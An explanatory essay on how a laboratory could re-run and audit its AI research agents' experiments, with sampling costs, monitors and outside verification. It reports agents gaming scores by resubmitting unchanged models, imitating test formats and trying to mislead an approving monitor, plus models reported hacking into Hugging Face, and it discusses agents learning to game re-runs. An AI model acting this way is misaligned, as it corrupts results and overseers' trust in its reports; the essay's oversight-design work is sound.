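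The engineer can measure how much the two checkers' errors overlap by planting 100 faults in sound experiments and giving them all to both checkers. If each misses about 20 faults, and about four of those are the same, their errors are close to independent. If 15 are the same, the second checker adds very little, and she should try another model or a person. The test may make a checker built on the same model as the original agent look better than it is, because people choose the planted faults, while the faults that get into real experiments are the ones the agent failed to notice as it worked.

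Without a second model, an ordinary program can run the training script on a clean machine and test whether the new score falls within the tolerance. The program won't share the agent's assumptions about data or baselines, but it can't detect leaks, gamed metrics or poor design. Finding those takes judgement from a model or a person, and then it matters a great deal whether the checker thinks like the agent.

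## How would a laboratory re-run a share of its agents' experiments?

A laboratory could have a program re-run a sample of its agents' experiments and have a person investigate any results that differ from the originals. This is not established practice, but conference committees and researchers who work with agents have already tried many of its parts.

### How much there is to check

In September 2026, Anthropic published a post on the pace of its AI development. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that in August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any given time on the company's most-used internal platform. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, where "led" means that it could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. In the same month, OpenAI announced that its own system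 could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Anthropic already has a program that checks all of its agents' actions before they take effect. In August the program blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic designed this monitoring to catch threats, so it would probably miss a faulty experiment that an agent ran honestly.

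These figures are counts of agents and decisions, not experiments. If each of the 30,000 agents finished one experiment a week, the company would have about 130,000 results a month. It would need about 3,000 full-time staff to read them all, at half a day per experiment.

### How one research team checked 1,601 methods

Some checks can cover every result without anyone re-running the experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. The agents proposed 1,601 training methods, far more than a person could re-run, so Chen and colleagues built other checks into the system.

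Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, data and settings, and the system froze the text before there were any results. One monitor, also a language model, read the code to check that the method used no test data and copied no answers from a stronger model. Another monitor compared the code with the paper. An agent that edited its code after they approved it had to apply again. A separate program then scored the trained model, and the operating system prevented the agents from accessing a hidden set of test questions.

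Chen and colleagues also tried the best methods in simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These tests are better evidence of whether a method is useful than an exact re-run would be, but they don't measure how much of the original score was luck. The top score for each behaviour was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it is too high on average, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

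Training each method again with different seeds would help measure how much of its result was luck, and would take little compute. Each method needed about 30 minutes on one GPU, so three new runs of each of the ten winning methods would take about 15 hours. Re-running all 1,601 methods once would take about 800 hours, plus the time to evaluate the models. A person couldn't inspect that many re-runs, but a program could do them and report only the results that disagree with the originals.

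### From an agent's claim to a confirmed result

Suppose the engineer's laboratory sets up a monthly check. Before anyone decides what to re-run, the agent has to submit a list of claims, each with the reported number, the baseline and the command that produces both. Since authors can leave awkward results off such a list, anyone who plans to rely on a result can add it. For planned experiments, the agent can describe the method before the first run, as Chen and colleagues required.

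The agent then packages the code, the data, the software environment and the logs of all its runs, including those it abandoned. A recording program should write the logs so that the agent can't edit them. Keahey and colleagues distinguish between a snapshot of the whole environment, which is often best for a re-run soon afterward, and a recipe for rebuilding it, which may last longer but takes more work and is more error-prone. The laboratory will re-run the experiment within days, so a snapshot is enough for most results. It could also ask for a recipe when a result is likely to matter for years.

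The agent should also have to start its package on a clean machine before the laboratory accepts the result as finished. Human authors often skip this step. One speaker at the workshop that Keahey and colleagues describe had studied artifacts from the SC24 conference and found that most authors had never run their own.

The laboratory waits until then to choose what to re-run. A program that the agents can't influence draws a random sample from the job scheduler's list of completed experiments, not from a list that the agents wrote. The laboratory also re-runs every experiment whose result supports an important decision, such as the engineer's choice of a training method for the expensive run.

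The re-run takes place in an environment that the original agent can't alter. Chen and colleagues kept their hidden test data under a separate user account, which may be too weak a barrier for more capable agents. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked into Hugging Face's systems. A separate machine would be safer, with a read-only copy of the package and only the network access the experiment needs.

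An ordinary program can do most of the re-runs. If a package needs a small repair, a second agent could make it without seeing the number the package is supposed to reproduce. Agents have become much better at such work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rates on CORE-Bench, the test of re-running published code, rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later.

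The program compares the two results using a tolerance that the laboratory set in advance. It should also look at all the re-runs together, because a tolerance wide enough to allow for chance can hide a consistent loss. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their test could miss drops of up to 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following fell with all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and every method passed. Likewise, if 80 of 100 re-runs showed a smaller gain than the agent had reported, something would probably be inflating the original figures, even if each pair of results agreed within its tolerance.

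For each re-run, the laboratory records the claim, the original and new results, the tolerance, the hardware, the software and the seeds. It should separately count the packages that don't run and follow up on them, since otherwise an agent could escape the check by submitting a broken package.

Finally, a named person handles disagreements between the original results and the re-runs. She needs the authority to order more runs and to stop anyone from using the result in the meantime. She reads the code and logs to work out whether the original was wrong, the re-run was faulty or chance explains the difference. If the original was wrong, she also looks for other experiments that used the same code, because one bug may have spoiled dozens of results.

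### What 100 re-runs a month would find

Assume that the laboratory's agents report 2,000 results a month, that 2% of them (40) are wrong, and that the laboratory re-runs 100 chosen at random. Each result in the sample has a 98% chance of being right, so the chance that the sample contains at least one wrong result is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

A re-run won't expose every wrong result, since it misses faults such as leaked test data. If it exposes 60% of them, the chance of finding at least one is

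1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.6)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

So in three months out of ten, the laboratory would find no wrong results even though 40 were wrong. After one such month, it could say with 95% confidence only that the error rate was below about 5%. Over six months of re-runs, it would find about seven wrong results and estimate an error rate of about 2%, with a plausible range from 0.8% to 4%.

Random sampling is therefore a reasonable way to measure how reliable the agents are, but a poor way to protect any one decision from a wrong result. A particular wrong result has a 5% chance of being sampled and a 3% chance of being detected. The table is based on the assumptions that each re-run costs $200 and that 50 of the 2,000 results support important decisions.

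| What the laboratory re-runs | Monthly cost | Wrong results exposed, on average | Chance of exposing a particular wrong result behind an important decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | $20,000 | 1.2 | 3% |
| All 50 important results, plus 100 of the others at random | $30,000 | 1.8 | 60% |
| All 2,000 | $400,000 | 24 | 60% |

Exposing an error costs about $16,700 under all three plans, because the example assumes that important results are no more likely to be wrong than others. The second plan is the best value because it concentrates on the most damaging errors. Re-running everything would make sense only if an ordinary wrong result cost the laboratory more than $16,700, or if a re-run cost much less than $200.

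The table leaves out the cost of false alarms. If the tolerance is a 95% band, about five of the 98 correct results in a random sample of 100 will fall outside it by chance. The named person would then have about six disagreements to examine each month, of which only one or two would be real errors. At half a day each and $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, that adds about $3,600 a month. Extra runs would show which re-runs were unlucky. If the original run was lucky, the extra runs would still disagree with it, and the laboratory should correct the reported figure.

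The $200 has to cover the baseline and enough seeds for a fair comparison, so it may be too low for many machine-learning experiments. The cost of a random sample of fixed size doesn't depend on how many experiments the agents run. If they produced 130,000 results a month with the same error rate, 100 random re-runs would still cost $20,000 and have an 87% chance of including a wrong result, while re-running everything would cost $26 million. But any particular wrong result would have less than a 0.1% chance of being in the sample, so the laboratory would depend even more on identifying its important results.

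Re-running a fixed share of all experiments would take a lot of computing power at that scale. Repeating 5% of them at full size would take roughly 5% as much as the experiments themselves. By comparison, all of Anthropic's safety work took about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to Raj. A laboratory would do better to choose the sample size based on how precisely it wants to know the error rate, and to use partial checks for experiments that run for weeks.

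### Who should do the checking

Another team in the same laboratory is the easiest choice, because it already has the hardware and the code stays inside the laboratory. Physicists at CERN similarly use two independent detectors so that one group can replicate the other's experiments. But an internal team answers to the same management and may be under pressure to approve a result that everyone is waiting for. It may also use the same models as the team it is checking, and so miss the same errors.

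An outside auditor has less reason to be lenient. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was that Anthropic relied on a survey about model use that had a small sample and unsuitable questions. A critical outside reader can spot such problems without re-running anything, but can't tell whether a reported accuracy is real.

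Secrecy makes an auditor's work harder for others to trust. In November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had given METR unreleased benchmark scores and interviews with staff, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The company then redacted much of the report. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR said the redactions included some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk.

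Re-runs should be easier to audit confidentially than a broad argument about risk. The auditor could draw the sample, watch the re-runs on the laboratory's own machines, and publish only how many matched the original results, differed or failed to run. Readers would still have to trust the auditor, but they wouldn't need to see any code to understand the counts. According to Ghaffary, Anthropic says it will embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'. That access would probably be enough for such an audit, although Ghaffary doesn't mention re-runs as part of the plan.

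A standing service could check results after publication. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) proposes that journals and conference proceedings accept verification reports from any independent research group. Each report would list the claims checked, compare the results and state the acceptable tolerance. The group would also have to attest to its independence. If reviewers accepted the report, the paper would get a badge linking to it.

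López-Moreno and colleagues would limit each paper to one Reproduced badge and one Replicated badge, so that verifiers don't all pick the same famous papers. Reviewers would also assess reports of failed reproductions, authors could respond, and the journal would link confirmed failures to the paper. This improves on ordinary artifact evaluation, where authors decide whether to take part and a failure usually isn't made public. A verifier who suspected a flaw would also have less reason to keep quiet and just match the reported numbers.

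The service would be too slow for a laboratory's daily decisions. López-Moreno and colleagues suggest a pilot of five to ten papers over six months, while the laboratory in the example would re-run 600 results in that time. Most of an agent's experiments will also never appear in a paper. The service would be more useful for the few that do, because outsiders could check them without the laboratory's permission.

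López-Moreno and colleagues prefer human verifiers for now because people are accountable for their work and agents may be expensive or unreliable. They would accept reliable agents later, with a badge showing that an agent did the verification. People can cheat too, and they anticipate "verification mills" that sell fabricated reports. If a paper with a badge turned out not to be reproducible, the journal would investigate the team that verified it.

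A laboratory can combine these options. An internal program could do the monthly re-runs, and an outside auditor could repeat a few of them and review how the named person settled the disagreements. The auditor should choose which re-runs to repeat, for the same reason that the agents shouldn't choose their own sample.

### Agents that learn what the check rewards

If an agent's results count only when they pass a re-run, the agent may learn to pass re-runs without doing better research. Chen and colleagues saw early signs of this kind of behaviour when their monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 agent records (2.4%). In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One resubmission reached the top three for its problem by luck, but none became a reported result.

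In ten cases, agents built training data that imitated the format of a test, and in eight they tried to mislead the monitor that approved proposals (some did more than one of these). None of these attempts reached the top three. The 2.4% includes only cheating the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. They warn that an agent more intent on its reward could select favourable runs or tamper with the scoring.

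A laboratory can make repeated submissions pointless by averaging all the scores for the same model instead of keeping the best. It can choose the seeds for the re-run itself, so that an agent gains nothing from finding a lucky one. It should also set how far the re-run result may differ from the original, because an agent could set that tolerance so wide that almost any result would count as agreeing.

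An agent could also make re-runs agree with its results more often without cheating. It could run only small, safe experiments, or make claims so modest that no re-run would contradict them, but its research would become less useful. To avoid encouraging this, the laboratory could keep the outcomes of re-runs out of the agents' training and judge the value of the research separately. It should also reward a checking agent equally for agreement and disagreement, provided the evidence supports the verdict.

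Even so, agents might gradually come to make mostly errors that re-runs miss. The laboratory could watch for this by planting known errors every month. If the re-runs still expose 60% of the planted errors but no longer expose any real ones, either the agents have become more careful or their remaining errors are ones that re-runs can't detect. The laboratory could find out which by asking a person to read a few randomly chosen experiments in full.
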